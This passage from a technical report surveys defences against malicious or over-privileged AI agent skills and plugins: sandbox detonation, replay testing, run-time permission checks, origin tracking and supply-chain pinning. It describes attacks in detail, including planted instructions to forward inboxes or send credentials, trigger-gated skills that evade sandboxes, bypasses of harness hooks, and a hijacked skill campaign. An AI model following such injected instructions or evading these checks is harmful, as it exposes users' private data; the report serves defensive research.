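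A SkillDetonate test takes about 153 seconds and 14,100 tokens per skill, compared with 21 seconds for the Cisco scanner in the same experiment. But a marketplace needs to run the test only once for each version it reviews.

### Replaying a task without one action

SkillDetonate can show that a skill sent data, but not whether the user's request called for it. SkillScope, by Wu and colleagues, addresses this by applying their task-based definition of over-privilege, which involves rerunning the task without the action.

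Wu and colleagues describe a real skill that keeps a local record of a user's periods of concentrated work. A user might ask it for a graph of the last seven days, which requires reading the record and drawing the graph. The skill also includes instructions for the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account, along with details of the machine, its network settings and the user's command history.

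SkillScope first turns the skill into an execution graph. Each action becomes a node with an operation and an object, such as "send" and "report", and a link to the passage or line of code it came from. Conditions are also nodes. The edges represent the order of actions, the movement of data, calls from the instructions to scripts, and the results those scripts return. A parser extracts the graph from code, and a language model helps convert the prose in SKILL.md.

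A language model then compares each action with the skill's stated purpose and keeps the doubtful ones as candidates. This step is designed to keep too many actions rather than too few, because later steps can dismiss a harmless candidate but do not test actions dropped here. On a test set of 200 skills, it kept 281 of the 289 actions that belonged among the candidates, plus 129 that did not.

SkillScope also uses the graph to create the tasks. For each path that leads to a candidate, it has a language model write a request that should take the agent along that path. If the path needs a code repository or a data file, SkillScope creates a small sample. In the test, 249 of 261 paths ran as intended.

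When Wu and colleagues wrote the requests from the skills' descriptions alone, the number of over-privileged skills they detected fell from 95 to 76 out of 100. Tasks based on the description tend to miss concealed functions because an author is unlikely to mention them there.

For each request, SkillScope runs the skill once as written and once without the candidate action. If the action comes from an instruction, SkillScope deletes that step. If it comes from code, SkillScope disables only that behaviour, for example by making a function return immediately, so the rest of the script can still run. A language model uses the first run to judge whether the request authorised the action, and both runs to judge whether the task needed it.

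SkillScope correctly identified 95 of the 100 over-privileged skills and wrongly flagged 6 of the 100 benign ones, for an F1 score, which combines precision with the share of over-privileged skills detected, of 94.53%. When a model judged necessity without seeing either run, SkillScope identified only 82 over-privileged skills and wrongly flagged 25 benign ones. Precision could differ in a real marketplace, where over-privileged and benign skills are not evenly split.

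Wu and colleagues then applied SkillScope to 68,312 real skills. It found possible over-privilege in 8,328 and confirmed it in 6,590, or 9.6% of the total. They manually checked 300 of the positive results and found that about 94% were correct, after weighting for the makeup of the sample. The over-privileged actions came from instructions in 5,541 skills and from code in 1,498; 449 skills had both. Most of these skills may not be malicious, since an author can easily write an instruction that collects more information than a task requires.

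SkillScope builds its graph from the files, which limits what the graph can show about run-time content. A command that a script assembles appears only as the code that starts it, and instructions on a remote server have no nodes. The figure of 249 out of 261 paths measures coverage of what the graph contains. A reviewer could combine the two methods by recording the actions in a run, including those absent from the graph, and then removing them one at a time in replays.

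### Detonation across marketplaces

Liu and colleagues used pattern matching and a language model to select 4,287 suspicious skills from the 98,380 they started with, which came from two registries. They ran all of the suspicious skills, and 762 showed at least one warning sign, such as a decoy credential in outgoing traffic or a connection to an undocumented server. Two researchers then examined the logs and code of those 762 skills and confirmed 157 as malicious. The registries removed all 157 after the team reported them.

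Most of the other 605 were benign tools with security-related functions, such as credential managers and penetration-testing software. Without the manual review, about four in five of the sandbox's warnings would have wrongly flagged a tool as malicious. A tool wrongly flagged as malicious may still have used access it didn't declare, so a reviewer who tests for scope violations should keep those logs.

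The 157 confirmed malicious skills are 0.16% of the original collection, but this is not an estimate of how common malicious skills are. The researchers never ran the 94,093 skills that their initial selection excluded, and a single actor published more than half of the confirmed cases. Their method also has a narrower scope than SkillScope. When Wu and colleagues tried it on their 200 labelled skills, it flagged only 19 of the 100 that were over-privileged.

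Pandey and colleagues made no such selection and ran all but three of their 6,309 listings. This let them compare the capabilities a model inferred from each listing's files with the tools the sandbox recorded.

| Capability | Listings where the model inferred it | Listings where the sandbox recorded it |
|---|---|---|
| Running shell commands | about 50% | 518 (8.2%) |
| Sending data over the network | 31% | 286 (4.5%) |
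| Reading credentials | 13% | 344 (5.5%) |
| Writing files | 31% | 2,571 (40.8%) |

The model classified half of the listings as capable of running shell commands, but only about one in twelve ran them in the sandbox. The researchers attribute the gap to coverage, because one session exercises few of a skill's possible paths. This is plausible, but the model may also have inferred capabilities that some skills lack. In the last row, more listings wrote files than the model had classified as capable of it, presumably because agents write files whatever skill they have loaded.

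The shell figure of 518 listings is especially uncertain. The sandbox's process records show language interpreters, which agents often start through a shell, in 1,448 listings. The sandbox also recorded reads of environment variables in 518 listings, and the researchers analysed 518 listings with Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead of Haiku 4.5, so the figure may partly reflect how they processed one batch. The ratio of one half to one twelfth illustrates the coverage problem but does not measure it well.

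File inspection and detonation also flagged mostly different listings. Inspection found signs of malicious intent in 303 and detonation in 44, with only 11 in common. A sandbox run cannot detect some threats. In one family of listings, a setup script writes lasting changes to the agent's configuration, but no other file in the skill refers to the script, so the agent had no reason to run it. The researchers found it only by reading the files.

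### How many runs a reviewer needs

If a behaviour occurs in a fraction *p* of runs and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a behaviour occurs in 5% of runs, the chance that it never appears in ten runs is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so a ten-run test detects it only about 40% of the time. To have a 95% chance of detecting it, the reviewer needs 59 runs, the smallest *n* for which 0.95ⁿ is at most 0.05.

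| How often the behaviour occurs | Chance of seeing it in one run | Chance of seeing it in ten runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of runs | 50% | 99.9% | 5 |
| 20% of runs | 20% | 89% | 14 |
| 5% of runs | 5% | 40% | 59 |
| 1% of runs | 1% | 10% | 299 |

A behaviour that occurs in 5% of runs has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 59 runs, which would take about two and a half hours per skill at SkillDetonate's average of 153 seconds per run. The chance is between 14% and 23% with the three to five runs in Liu and colleagues' study, and 5% with the single run that most listings in Pandey and colleagues' sample received.

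The reviewer can use the same formula to interpret a test that finds no violations. If ten independent runs contain no violation, the reviewer can conclude with 95% confidence only that violations occur in fewer than about 26% of runs. After 59 clean runs, the limit is about 5%. These limits apply only to the tasks and settings tested. A plugin that stays within its permissions in 59 requests for a summary on screen may exceed them when a user asks it to publish one.

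### Behaviour that depends on a trigger

The calculation assumes that each run is an independent chance to see the behaviour. This is reasonable if the behaviour depends on the model's random choices, which vary between runs, but not if it depends on a condition that is the same in every run.

Suppose a plugin uploads files only on machines with a certain kind of project, which 5% of users have. If the sandbox is a copy of a randomly chosen user's machine, there is a 5% chance that it contains such a project. Running the plugin ten times in that sandbox still gives a 5% chance of revealing the upload, because either every run meets the condition or none does. Running it once in each of ten sandboxes, copied from independently chosen users' machines, would raise the chance to about 40%. If the plugin's author has picked a condition that 5% of users meet but sandboxes never do, the chance is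 zero for any number of runs.

Liu and colleagues reviewed 413 of the 4,130 suspicious skills that they had run but not confirmed as malicious. Of those 413, 93.2% contained triggers that had not fired during the 60-second run, and 1.9% were attacks that needed more than one session. If 1.9% of all 4,130 were such attacks, the study missed about 80 of them, half the number of malicious skills it confirmed.

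The larger group is harder to interpret because harmless skills can also wait for a certain input or date. At the sample's rate, this group would include about 3,850 skills. If even one in twenty of them used its trigger to launch an attack, undetected malicious skills would outnumber confirmed ones.

A reviewer can test more possible triggers by changing the date, files, account and operating system between runs. Some runs should keep their files and settings for a second session, so that the record includes any permissions the plugin wrote in the first. Ji and colleagues also recommend simulating outside services realistically and varying the wording of requests. They warn that a skill may prompt the agent to consider whether it is in a sandbox and act accordingly, so the trigger can depend partly on the agent's judgment.

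The plugin's files can help a reviewer choose which conditions to vary. SkillScope's graph has nodes for the conditions it finds in instructions and code, and a reviewer could set up a run to satisfy each one. This does not work for a condition that a remote server checks, since the server's owner can decide from outside the sandbox when to send the harmful content.

Malware analysts have also used forced execution, making a program take a branch whether or not its condition is true. The agent that Ji and colleagues propose would do the same for instructions in prose. Forcing branches can expose behaviour that ordinary runs miss, but it may also combine branches that could never occur together. A reviewer who finds a violation this way still has to check that a real session could reach it.

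## Checking each action while the plugin runs

A plugin that waits for a trigger can pass a sandbox test and then take its first undeclared action on a user's machine. An action check runs on that machine, where the harness or the operating system decides whether to allow each action before it takes effect.

When an action is checked at run time, any command that a script assembled has its final text, and any address has its final value. The check therefore doesn't need to assume anything about what the plugin will build. It also applies regardless of what triggered the action.

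The check also has disadvantages. It must finish within the time a user is willing to wait, it cannot rerun the session without the plugin to find out what caused an action, and it interrupts real work whenever it wrongly blocks an action.

### From an intercepted action to a decision

Suppose the report plugin's command asks the operating system to create the summary file. A complete check takes five steps:

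1. *Intercept the action.* The request has to wait until the check has finished. A monitor that only records actions helps an investigator but prevents nothing.
2. *Identify the plugin.* The check has to establish that the request comes from the report plugin rather than from another plugin or the agent's own work.
3. *Compute the required privilege.* Creating a file needs filesystem WRITE.
4. *Compare it with the declared scope.* The report plugin declared filesystem READ, which does not cover the request.
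5. *Allow, ask or deny.* The check can refuse the request or put it to the user. If the user agrees, the file appears, but the action is still a scope violation.

Bhardwaj specifies a sandbox that checks every action against the skill's declared permission level. If that level is too low for the action, the sandbox denies the action and records a finding. He then states a theorem that, in a suitable sandbox, no action can exceed the skill's declared level on any resource, even if the skill constructs the action at run time.

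A suitable sandbox must check every action, give skills no ambient authority, and prevent them from forging capabilities. A skill can hold a capability only if it had it from the start, created the resource itself, or received the capability from its creator or another holder. Under these conditions, it follows almost immediately that a skill cannot exceed its declared permissions, because the sandbox blocks any action that fails the check. Building such a sandbox is the difficult part. Bhardwaj calls the result a "design theorem" and leaves the sandbox to future work. The first version of SkillFortify only inspects files, so its users do not have this protection.

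### Tool calls and system calls

A harness can check each tool call before passing it on. At that point it has the name of the tool, the arguments, the user's request and a list of the skills it has loaded. But once a shell command starts, the program it runs sends its requests directly to the operating system, so the harness can't check them.

The operating system handles those later requests. It can refuse to open a file, start a program or connect to a server, whatever language the script uses and however it built the command. But the operating system normally enforces the rights of a user account, and the agent and all its skills run under the same account. When the agent edits a file for the user, it makes the same kind of request as a plugin's script does when it creates a file.

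For the report plugin, the harness starts a script that builds a command to save and upload the summary. The plugin declared shell WRITE, filesystem READ and network READ.

| Action | Check at the tool call | Check at the operating system |
|---|---|---|
| Start the assembled command | Receives one shell call and allows it, because the plugin declared shell WRITE | Receives the finished command line and allows the process to start |
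| Save the summary as a file | Receives no request | Can deny the request, if it can connect the process to the plugin |
| Upload the file | Receives no request | Can deny the connection, if it has a list of the servers the plugin may contact |

The last row is hard to enforce. The plugin declared network READ to fetch a template, but a firewall can't easily tell an encrypted upload from an encrypted download. In practice, the operating system has to allow or block traffic by destination. That stops the upload if it goes to a server that the plugin has no reason to contact, but not if the plugin's author hosts the template and receives the summaries at the same address.

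The harness can connect each process to a plugin by starting that plugin's programs in a separate container or under a separate account. The operating system then applies that container's or account's limits to every program that runs there. This works well for tool servers, which are already separate programs. But a skill also acts through the agent's own tools, and a container around the skill's scripts would not cover those calls.

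### Enforcing a skill's manifest

SkillGuard, by Pan and colleagues, uses the harness's hooks to check skills as they run. One hook sets up the policy when a session starts, and another checks each tool call before it runs. SkillGuard requires no change to the harness apart from a table that translates the harness's tool names into SkillGuard's capabilities.

The policy combines default rules for the workspace, the manifest of each loaded skill and the approvals that the user gives during the session. Each entry specifies a capability and whether to allow the action, ask the user or deny it. An entry can also have a priority, used when two rules conflict, and constraints such as a permitted folder. When SkillGuard asks, the user can allow the action once, allow it for the session or deny it. Allowing it for the session copies the constraints of the original entry, so permission to write in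 one folder does not extend to others.

The paper gives two accounts of what happens when a skill needs a capability that no entry covers. In one, the user decides whether to allow the action. In the other, which appears in the description of the tests, SkillGuard blocks it. Blocking is safer, since a user who has already answered many prompts may approve the undeclared action without much thought.

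SkillGuard is also weaker at identifying which plugin is responsible for an action. As Pan and colleagues describe it, the check compares each action with the permissions of the whole session, which include those of every loaded skill. If the report plugin's instructions led the model to post a file to the web, and another loaded skill had declared that permission, the action would pass the check. Each permission entry can record which skill it came from, so a stricter version could compare the action with one skill's entries alone, but it would first have to work out which skill had prompted the action.

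The language model infers what a shell command needs just before the command runs, so its analysis covers text that the agent assembled during the session. If this analysis fails, SkillGuard blocks the command. But when a script will assemble another command after it starts, the model has to predict that command from the script's code, much as an analyser does before installation. It might correctly predict that the report plugin's script will upload something, but it cannot read a command that a server hasn't sent yet.

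#### How SkillGuard performed

Pan and colleagues ran 50 cases from SkillInject in three harnesses. The benchmark pairs safe skills with versions containing a malicious instruction, which either blends into the skill's normal procedure ("contextual") or stands out ("obvious"). A language model read the record of each run and judged whether the attack had succeeded and whether the agent had completed the user's task.

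The table gives the results without and with SkillGuard. The task figures come from the runs with contextual attacks and leave out tasks that the attack would have destroyed.

| Harness and model | Contextual attacks that succeeded | Obvious attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78% → 54% | 56% → 36% | 93% → 93% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4 mini | 24% → 6% | 48% → 14% | 98% → 78% |
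| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4% → 2% | 6% → 4% | 71% → 71% |
| All three | 35% → 21% | 37% → 18% | 87% → 81% |

SkillGuard cut successful attacks by roughly half when the instructions were obvious and by about two-fifths when they were contextual. The results varied widely between harnesses. In Gemini CLI, more than half of the contextual attacks still succeeded. Protection was much stronger in Codex CLI, but the agent failed about a fifth of the tasks it would otherwise have completed, which the researchers attribute partly to capabilities missing from the manifests. The Claude Code figures differ by only one attack in each column, so they are weak evidence of SkillGuard's effect.

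The researchers regard these results as a lower limit on the protection because they approved every request for a declared permission, whereas a real user might refuse some. But the test also favoured SkillGuard, because two researchers wrote the manifests from the safe versions of the skills, so the manifests never included what the attack needed. This resembles a case where someone tampers with a good skill and leaves its manifest alone. If a skill's author intends harm, that author also writes the manifest, and SkillGuard would enforce whatever it declared. The 50 cases also seem to come from only about 23 skills, since the manifests contain 171 entries at an average of 7.4 per skill.

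Many of the attacks that got through needed only declared permissions. One skill for handling email told the agent to forward every message in the inbox to an outside address, which requires the same permissions as sending an ordinary email. Another replaced politically sensitive words in a document the user had asked the agent to edit. By the definition used here, neither is a scope violation. A list of permitted recipients could stop the forwarding, but no list of permitted resources could block the word replacements without also blocking the edits the user wanted.

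The checks increased the agents' token use by about 25% on average. Their effect on running time depended on how an agent reacted to a refusal. Codex CLI looked for another way to proceed, and its average run grew from 190 to 365 seconds. Claude Code tended to stop, and its runs became shorter.

#### Typed tool calls

Metere builds the comparison into the function through which the harness sends every tool call. He gives this function a refinement type, which is an ordinary data type with a condition attached. For a skill with manifest *M*, the function accepts only

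{*e* : tool call | cap(*e*) ∈ *M*.caps},

where cap(*e*) is the capability that the call needs and *M*.caps is the declared set. If the type checker accepts the harness's code, and no other path leads to the tools, then no undeclared call can reach a tool, whatever the model requests.

A type checker examines the harness's code before it runs, but the model's calls arrive as text during the session, so the harness still has to test each call. In the released version, a small dispatcher does this and raises an error when a call needs an undeclared capability. The type prevents a programmer from accidentally writing a code path that skips the test.

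The guarantee covers only the name of the capability. Metere also derives a limit of log₂(|*D*| + 1) bits on how much information the model can leak through each call, where |*D*| is the number of declared capabilities. For the report plugin, which declares three, the limit is two bits. But this counts only the choice of capability. A permitted network call also has arguments, which can contain a whole document, so the formula does not limit how much information leaves the machine.

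The dispatcher also doesn't check what a script does after a permitted call. It would allow the report plugin's shell call, and Metere relies on his analysis of the files to reject the script before the plugin makes that call.

### Policies that follow the user's task

A manifest has to allow everything a plugin might need in any session. Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead sets limits for each task. A language model reads the user's request and the list of available tools, then writes rules about which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. Ordinary software, with no language model involved, checks every tool call against these rules. It refuses a call if any rule forbids it or no rule allows it. The agent then receives an error message and can try another way to do the task.

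An agent often learns what a task requires only after it has started. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to carry out the items in an email from Alice. At first, the policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent emails to be sent over Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model that writes the rules proposes letting the agent read mail and post to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the right Slack account, the model restricts posting to that account. However, one of the recent emails contains planted instructions to forward the inbox to a stranger. If these instructions deceive the model, it may propose a rule that lets the agent send email.

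Progent handles this by comparing each proposed policy with the current one. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P*′ is a narrowing if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

and an expansion if it allows even one call that *P* does not. The rules are logical conditions on a call's arguments, so a constraint solver can test this relation for all possible arguments without listing them. Narrowings take effect automatically, but an expansion needs approval. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can therefore only shrink or stay the same. Shi and colleagues call this property "monotonic confinement".

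Progent reduced successful attacks on two benchmarks that plant instructions in the data an agent reads. On AgentDojo, which covers banking, Slack, travel and office tasks, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, which has ten other scenarios, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many user tasks as without Progent. In both tests, the system automatically approved every expansion of permissions, to represent a careless user.

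Most of the improvement on AgentDojo came from the first policy, which the model writes before the agent has read anything untrusted. With that policy fixed for the whole task, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. When a person reviewed the first policy and every update that expanded it, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of updates expanded the policy, so this review would not often interrupt the user on similar tasks.

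The 2026 paper *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* argues that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that hostile text in a tool result may cause an update to loosen them. The solver partly addresses this objection by identifying every loosening. However, it cannot determine whether a loosening is justified, and when approval is automatic, nobody reviews that question.

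Shi and colleagues also assume that Progent's attacker controls data the agent reads, rather than writing the plugin. On ASB, most of the successful attacks used tools whose names and descriptions resembled those of legitimate tools and seemed relevant to the task. A plugin's author writes its tools' names and descriptions, and so could do the same. Shell calls are a further problem because Progent can examine the text of the command but not what the program does once it has started.

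An organisation could add a plugin's declared scope to Progent as a fixed policy, which the system applies before the task policy. It would have to write the limits as prohibitions, because the task policy applies to any call that the fixed policy has no rule for. A manifest entered as a list of allowed calls would not stop an undeclared call that the task policy permits. Any call the fixed policy allows goes through, even if the task policy forbids it. Under the paper's formula, the combined policy never allows more than the fixed policy does, but the algorithm guarantees only that a call the fixed policy forbids stays forbidden.

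### A container for each tool server

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) moves the check to the operating system. It runs each unmodified MCP server in its own container, so the limits apply to that one plugin and every program it starts.

In AgentBound, a manifest lists the general capabilities that a server needs, chosen from a set of 18 based mainly on Android's permissions. Before the server starts, the user or the agent's developer turns these into specific permissions. For example, "read files" becomes read access to one folder, and "use the network" becomes access to a named address. If the agent requests a permission that the manifest doesn't cover, AgentBound aborts the run.

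The container then makes only the approved folders visible, as read-only where the permission is limited to reading, and passes on only the approved environment variables. AgentBound installs the server's software first, then looks up the IP addresses of the approved hosts and blocks all other traffic, so the network limits don't apply during installation. The firewall filters by IP address, so it can't distinguish between two services that share one.

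In one of the paper's examples, the source code of a map search server names the expected map service. When the agent requests details of a place, the code builds a different address and contacts that instead. Someone skimming the code, or a check that looks for written-out addresses, may miss this. The connection fails inside the container because the new address is not on the list of allowed addresses, so AgentBound does not need to analyze how the code built it.

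If the report plugin were an MCP server, it couldn't save the summary to a read-only folder. The network rules would block the upload unless it went to the server that supplies the template.

Bühler and colleagues tested whether language models could produce manifests automatically from the code and documentation of 296 popular MCP servers. One model drafted five manifests for each server, and a stronger one combined them. The researchers sent 96 of the results to the servers' developers. Those who replied judged 80.9% of the manifests correct without changes and found no capability missing from the vocabulary.

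This figure measures the manifests rather than the protection they provide. If a malicious server's code openly reads private keys, a model that generates the manifest from that code may list the access as required, and a reviewer has to notice it. Run-time content is less of a problem. If only downloaded code needs a capability, the generated manifest may omit it, in which case the container blocks it.

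To test AgentBound, the researchers ran several malicious servers, some of their own and some real, and report that it blocked most of the threats. It added an average delay of 0.6 milliseconds. They exclude attacks that mislead the model without touching the system's resources, and they acknowledge that access control cannot stop misuse within the permitted limits.

The four designs would treat the report plugin quite differently.

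| Design | Source of the limits | Where it checks | The plugin's save and upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillGuard | Skill manifests, workspace defaults and user approvals | Before each tool call | Blocked if a model infers them from the script |
| Typed tool calls | The skill's manifest | When the harness sends a tool call | No check after the shell call |
| Progent | The user's task, plus any fixed policies | Before each tool call | No check after the shell call |
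| AgentBound | The server's manifest, with folders and addresses the user approves | In the server's container | Save blocked in a read-only folder; upload blocked unless it goes to a permitted address |

A harness could combine a check at the tool call with a container. The check can take account of the task, and the container can limit what a permitted command does.

### Permitted calls with an untrusted cause

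All these checks test whether an action is within some set of permissions, but they don't determine why the agent took it. Suppose the report plugin fetches a template containing an instruction to email the project records to a certain address, and the user also has a mail plugin that declares sending email. If the model follows that instruction, a stranger's text causes private data to leave the machine, even though the report plugin's request for the template and the mail plugin's email are both within scope.

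Origin tracking addresses this. SkillDetonate tracks origins with markers during a sandbox test. In a live session, a harness can use such markers to stop an action.

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) presents Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI), a system that splits an agent into two. A trusted agent plans the work and has the user's full access. An untrusted agent reads outside material and can't use any tools by default. Each holds an access token, a credential that outside services already use to limit what a program may do.

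When a tool returns untrusted data, PFI stores it in a table and gives the trusted agent only a label, such as "#DATA1", so a planted instruction never enters the context of the agent with the authority to carry it out.

In the paper's example, a user asks for an email with the date and place of a conference. The trusted agent searches the web and receives one label for a page's address and another for its text. It cannot read the date from a label, so it sends the text's label to the untrusted agent and asks for two pieces of text, a date and a location. The untrusted agent reads the page and answers, and PFI replaces the two answers with new labels. The trusted agent writes the email using these labels, and PFI replaces them with the real text when it makes the call to send the email.

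#### Two kinds of alert

Hiding the text prevents direct instructions from taking effect, but the data itself can still do harm. A web page might supply a false date or a link to a fraudulent site, which the email would then pass on. PFI therefore has a *data-flow guardrail*, which alerts the user when untrusted data appears in the final answer or in a tool call that the untrusted agent could not have made itself. The alert shows the data, its source and its intended use.

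Sometimes the user wants the agent to follow outside instructions, such as a program's installation guide. The trusted agent then has to read the guide and act on it. PFI permits this only if the trusted agent requests it and the user approves it in response to an alert from the *control-flow guardrail*. The user can refuse at that point if the guide comes from a fake repository. Both guardrails depend on the labels and on the type of answer the trusted agent requested, so no language model has to judge whether a text looks malicious.

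Kim and colleagues measured how often an agent completed its task while resisting attack, which they call the secure utility rate. On AgentDojo, an ordinary agent reached about 28% and PFI about 56%. On the operating-system tasks in AgentBench, the ordinary agent reached under 3% and PFI about 68%. No attack on PFI succeeded in either benchmark, but PFI still fell short of the combined standard in about 44% of the AgentDojo cases. A strict policy also produces many alerts. Users can reduce them by choosing to always trust a source, but later data from that source then goes unchecked.

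#### Applying origin tracking to plugins

PFI assumes that tools work as their developers intended and does not cover supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker supplies the software. It also lets a tool's developer label the tool's results as trusted. A malicious developer of a third-party plugin could use these labels to switch off the protection, so the user or an administrator would have to set them instead.

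Skills are harder to handle because they consist of instructions. If PFI treats SKILL.md as untrusted, the trusted agent cannot follow it without the user's approval. Once the user approves, the text enters the trusted agent's context, and nothing limits what it can lead the agent to do. The skill's declared scope could provide a middle ground between blocking the text and trusting it completely. PFI's data-flow guardrail already compares a tool call with what the untrusted agent may do. A harness could instead compare each call that depends on a skill's text with what that skill declared. An alert would then mean that the skill's text had led the agent beyond the skill's declared scope, which is close to this report's definition of a scope violation. The harness would still need a reliable way to tell which calls depended on the text.

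PFI's labels also don't track data inside a tool call. If the report plugin's script fetches the template and uploads the summary itself, the trusted agent handles neither, so the guardrails have nothing to examine. Tracking data inside the script requires a monitor in the operating system.

Shi and colleagues describe two other systems from 2025 that control the flow of untrusted data. CaMeL derives the order of steps and the movement of data from the user's request, so text the agent reads later cannot change either. Shi and colleagues note that CaMeL requires changes to the agent's internal design and affects how useful the agent is. A fixed plan works poorly for tasks like the email from Alice, where the agent learns the next step only by reading. FIDES labels data by confidentiality and trustworthiness and tracks those labels through the agent's operations, but someone has to label the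 data sources in advance.

Work in 2026 ties permissions more closely to the origin of a request. *Conflux* (2026) aims to prevent privilege escalation using "principal contexts", where a principal is a party to which a system grants rights. It cites PACE, another 2026 system, which deals with capability enforcement that accounts for where data came from.

### When the enforcing layer is at fault

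An action check protects nothing if an attacker can change its settings or bypass it. Pirch and colleagues compare the harness with the kernel, the part of an operating system that controls access to everything else. A kernel runs with higher privileges than the programs it supervises, so a fault in a program does not ordinarily give an attacker control of the kernel. The researchers examined four agents, OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw, and found that in all four, the code that controls access to files runs with the same privileges as the code that processes incoming material. An attacker who takes over the processing code could therefore interfere with the file checks as well.

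OpenClaw had accumulated more than 100 published vulnerabilities by May 2026, about six months after its release, 5 of them critical. Bhardwaj describes one, CVE-2026-25253, in the interface that controls the agent. The interface accepted a server address from a web link and sent the user's stored login token to that server without asking for confirmation. The token gave access to the component that can change tool policy and run commands. No plugin was involved, so this could have happened even if every plugin was within its declared scope. The error was trusting an address without checking where it came from. OpenClaw fixed it in a version released on 30 January 2026.

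Add-on checks have a similar weak point. The harness runs SkillGuard because of a line in its hook configuration file, and a plugin that could edit this file could remove the line. Pan and colleagues include installing hooks and changing the agent's policy among the permissions that need the strongest protection. But a script started by a permitted shell command can write to the file without another tool call, so the operating system also needs to protect the file. Users can install Progent as a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and its tool servers. Shi and colleagues point out that Progent then cannot check the agent's built-in tools, because calls to them never pass through the proxy. A developer can cover these tools by adding Progent to the agent's own code.

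## Keeping an approval valid when content changes

An approval applies to a plugin as it was when someone checked it. The reviewer examined a particular set of files and perhaps ran them in a sandbox, but users may run the plugin for months afterward. In that time, its author may update it, and the libraries it depends on or the web pages it sends the agent to may change. Security researchers call this problem time of check to time of use. In the textbook case, a program checks that a user may write to a file, but someone replaces the file before the program opens it, so the program opens a file it never checked.

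A cryptographic hash, a short value computed from a file's contents, can reveal such a replacement. Changing a single character produces a different hash. With a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A reviewer can store the hash with the approval, and the harness can recompute it before loading the file.

The hash covers only the bytes it was computed from. If SKILL.md contains a web address, the hash covers the address but not the page it returns. The page's owner can change the page later, and the hash of SKILL.md will still match.

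The report plugin from the earlier sections could change in four ways after approval, and a hash of its folder would reveal only one.

| What changes | Example | Hash of the plugin's folder | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plugin's own files | The author rewrites the upload script | Changes | Compare hashes with a lockfile |
| A dependency | The library that formats the summary gets a new release | Stays the same | Pin every package to a version and a hash |
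| A tool description on an MCP server | The server describes its "create report" tool differently | Stays the same if the server sends the text | Compare with the approved text and ask the user again |
| Instructions at an address | Someone rewrites the page that explains how to publish the report | Stays the same | Forbid them, copy them into the folder or treat them as untrusted data |

### The plugin's own files

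Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs a campaign in which skills turned malicious after people had begun to install them. On 2 July 2026, an attacker created a look-alike of the GitHub organisation behind Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and copied its repository, including its skills. By 5 July the copied skills were on skills.sh, a public registry owned by the cloud company Vercel. They were still identical to the genuine ones, so a reviewer would have been right to approve them.

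On 11 July the attacker added a setup document to the skills, with instructions for agents to download and run a program from the attacker's server. The program searched for passwords, keys and other credentials and sent them back. Zenity, a security vendor, noticed the skills on 1 August while preparing a conference talk.

A harness that had stored the hashes from 5 July could have refused the new version, but only if the hashes covered whole folders. The harmful command was in a secondary document that the agent opened only when it needed to install Paperclip. Some of the skills didn't contain the command but directed the agent to another skill that led to it. The attacker had also put malicious code elsewhere in the repository on 6 July, five days before changing the skills. A hash of a skill's folder would not have covered that code, which an agent would run if it installed Paperclip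 from the attacker's repository.

The registry had counted more than 1.7 million installs for the whole family by 2 August, but Zenity stresses that these are not unique users and that it doesn't know the number of victims. The total probably counts many installations several times, because people or automated systems seem to have usually installed the six skills together. When the skills were trending on 11 July, the leading one had 7,800 installs and all six together had 46,600, so their counts were almost equal. Some installs also came before 11 July and copied clean files, which would have become dangerous only after an update.

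The same attacker published two malicious packages on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. One was reported in under two hours and the other within an hour, whereas the skills stayed up for three weeks. Skill registries may receive less scrutiny, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the packages, unlike the skills, were malicious when they first appeared.

#### Lockfiles and updates

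A lockfile lists the exact components approved, usually with a hash for each. Bhardwaj describes MCPShield, whose lockfile stores hashes of MCP server configurations and so reveals unauthorised edits. SkillFortify's lockfile also records the chosen version of each component, a trust score and the status of the analysis. These entries tie a verdict to a particular version, so nobody can apply it to the next version by mistake.

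A hash mismatch shows that a file has changed but not whether the change is harmful, since an honest author's fix also produces a new hash. The practical response is to review the difference between the two versions and infer the plugin's capabilities again, because a small edit to a script can change what it assembles at run time. A matching hash can't make up for a poor review. Anyone who first approved the Paperclip copies after 11 July would have recorded the malicious version's hash as the approved one.

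Some plugin systems do not make this comparison. Red Hat (2026) warns in its guidance on Claude Code plugins that, without version pinning or a content hash, an update delivers whatever is on the repository's default branch at that moment. It adds that a skill may invoke a command, which calls a script, which reaches an MCP server, even though the user consented only to the installation.

The publisher's name is a poor substitute for a hash because control of a repository can pass to someone else. The security company AIR says it found 925 skills in active use that attackers had hijacked from their original maintainers, and that these skills reached 134,000 agents.

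#### When the pin does not hold

Some marketplaces pin each plugin to a reviewed commit, which is a saved state of a repository that git identifies by a hash. *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reported that this protection failed in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. All four agents requested the pinned commit from git but never verified that git had loaded it. AIR found the flaw in May and named it Plugin4Shell.

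In the first three agents, someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make the commit's identifier ambiguous, and git might then load different code. Gemini CLI had a separate flaw with the same result. According to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, the missing step was a final check of which commit was active after the download. Without it, the agent could run code that nobody had reviewed, even if the approval was careful and the stored hash was correct.

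Automatic updates made the flaw worse because Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default and repeat the unverified step each time. When a marketplace moved its pin to a newer commit, the substituted code could reach machines where the plugin was already installed, without any action by the user.

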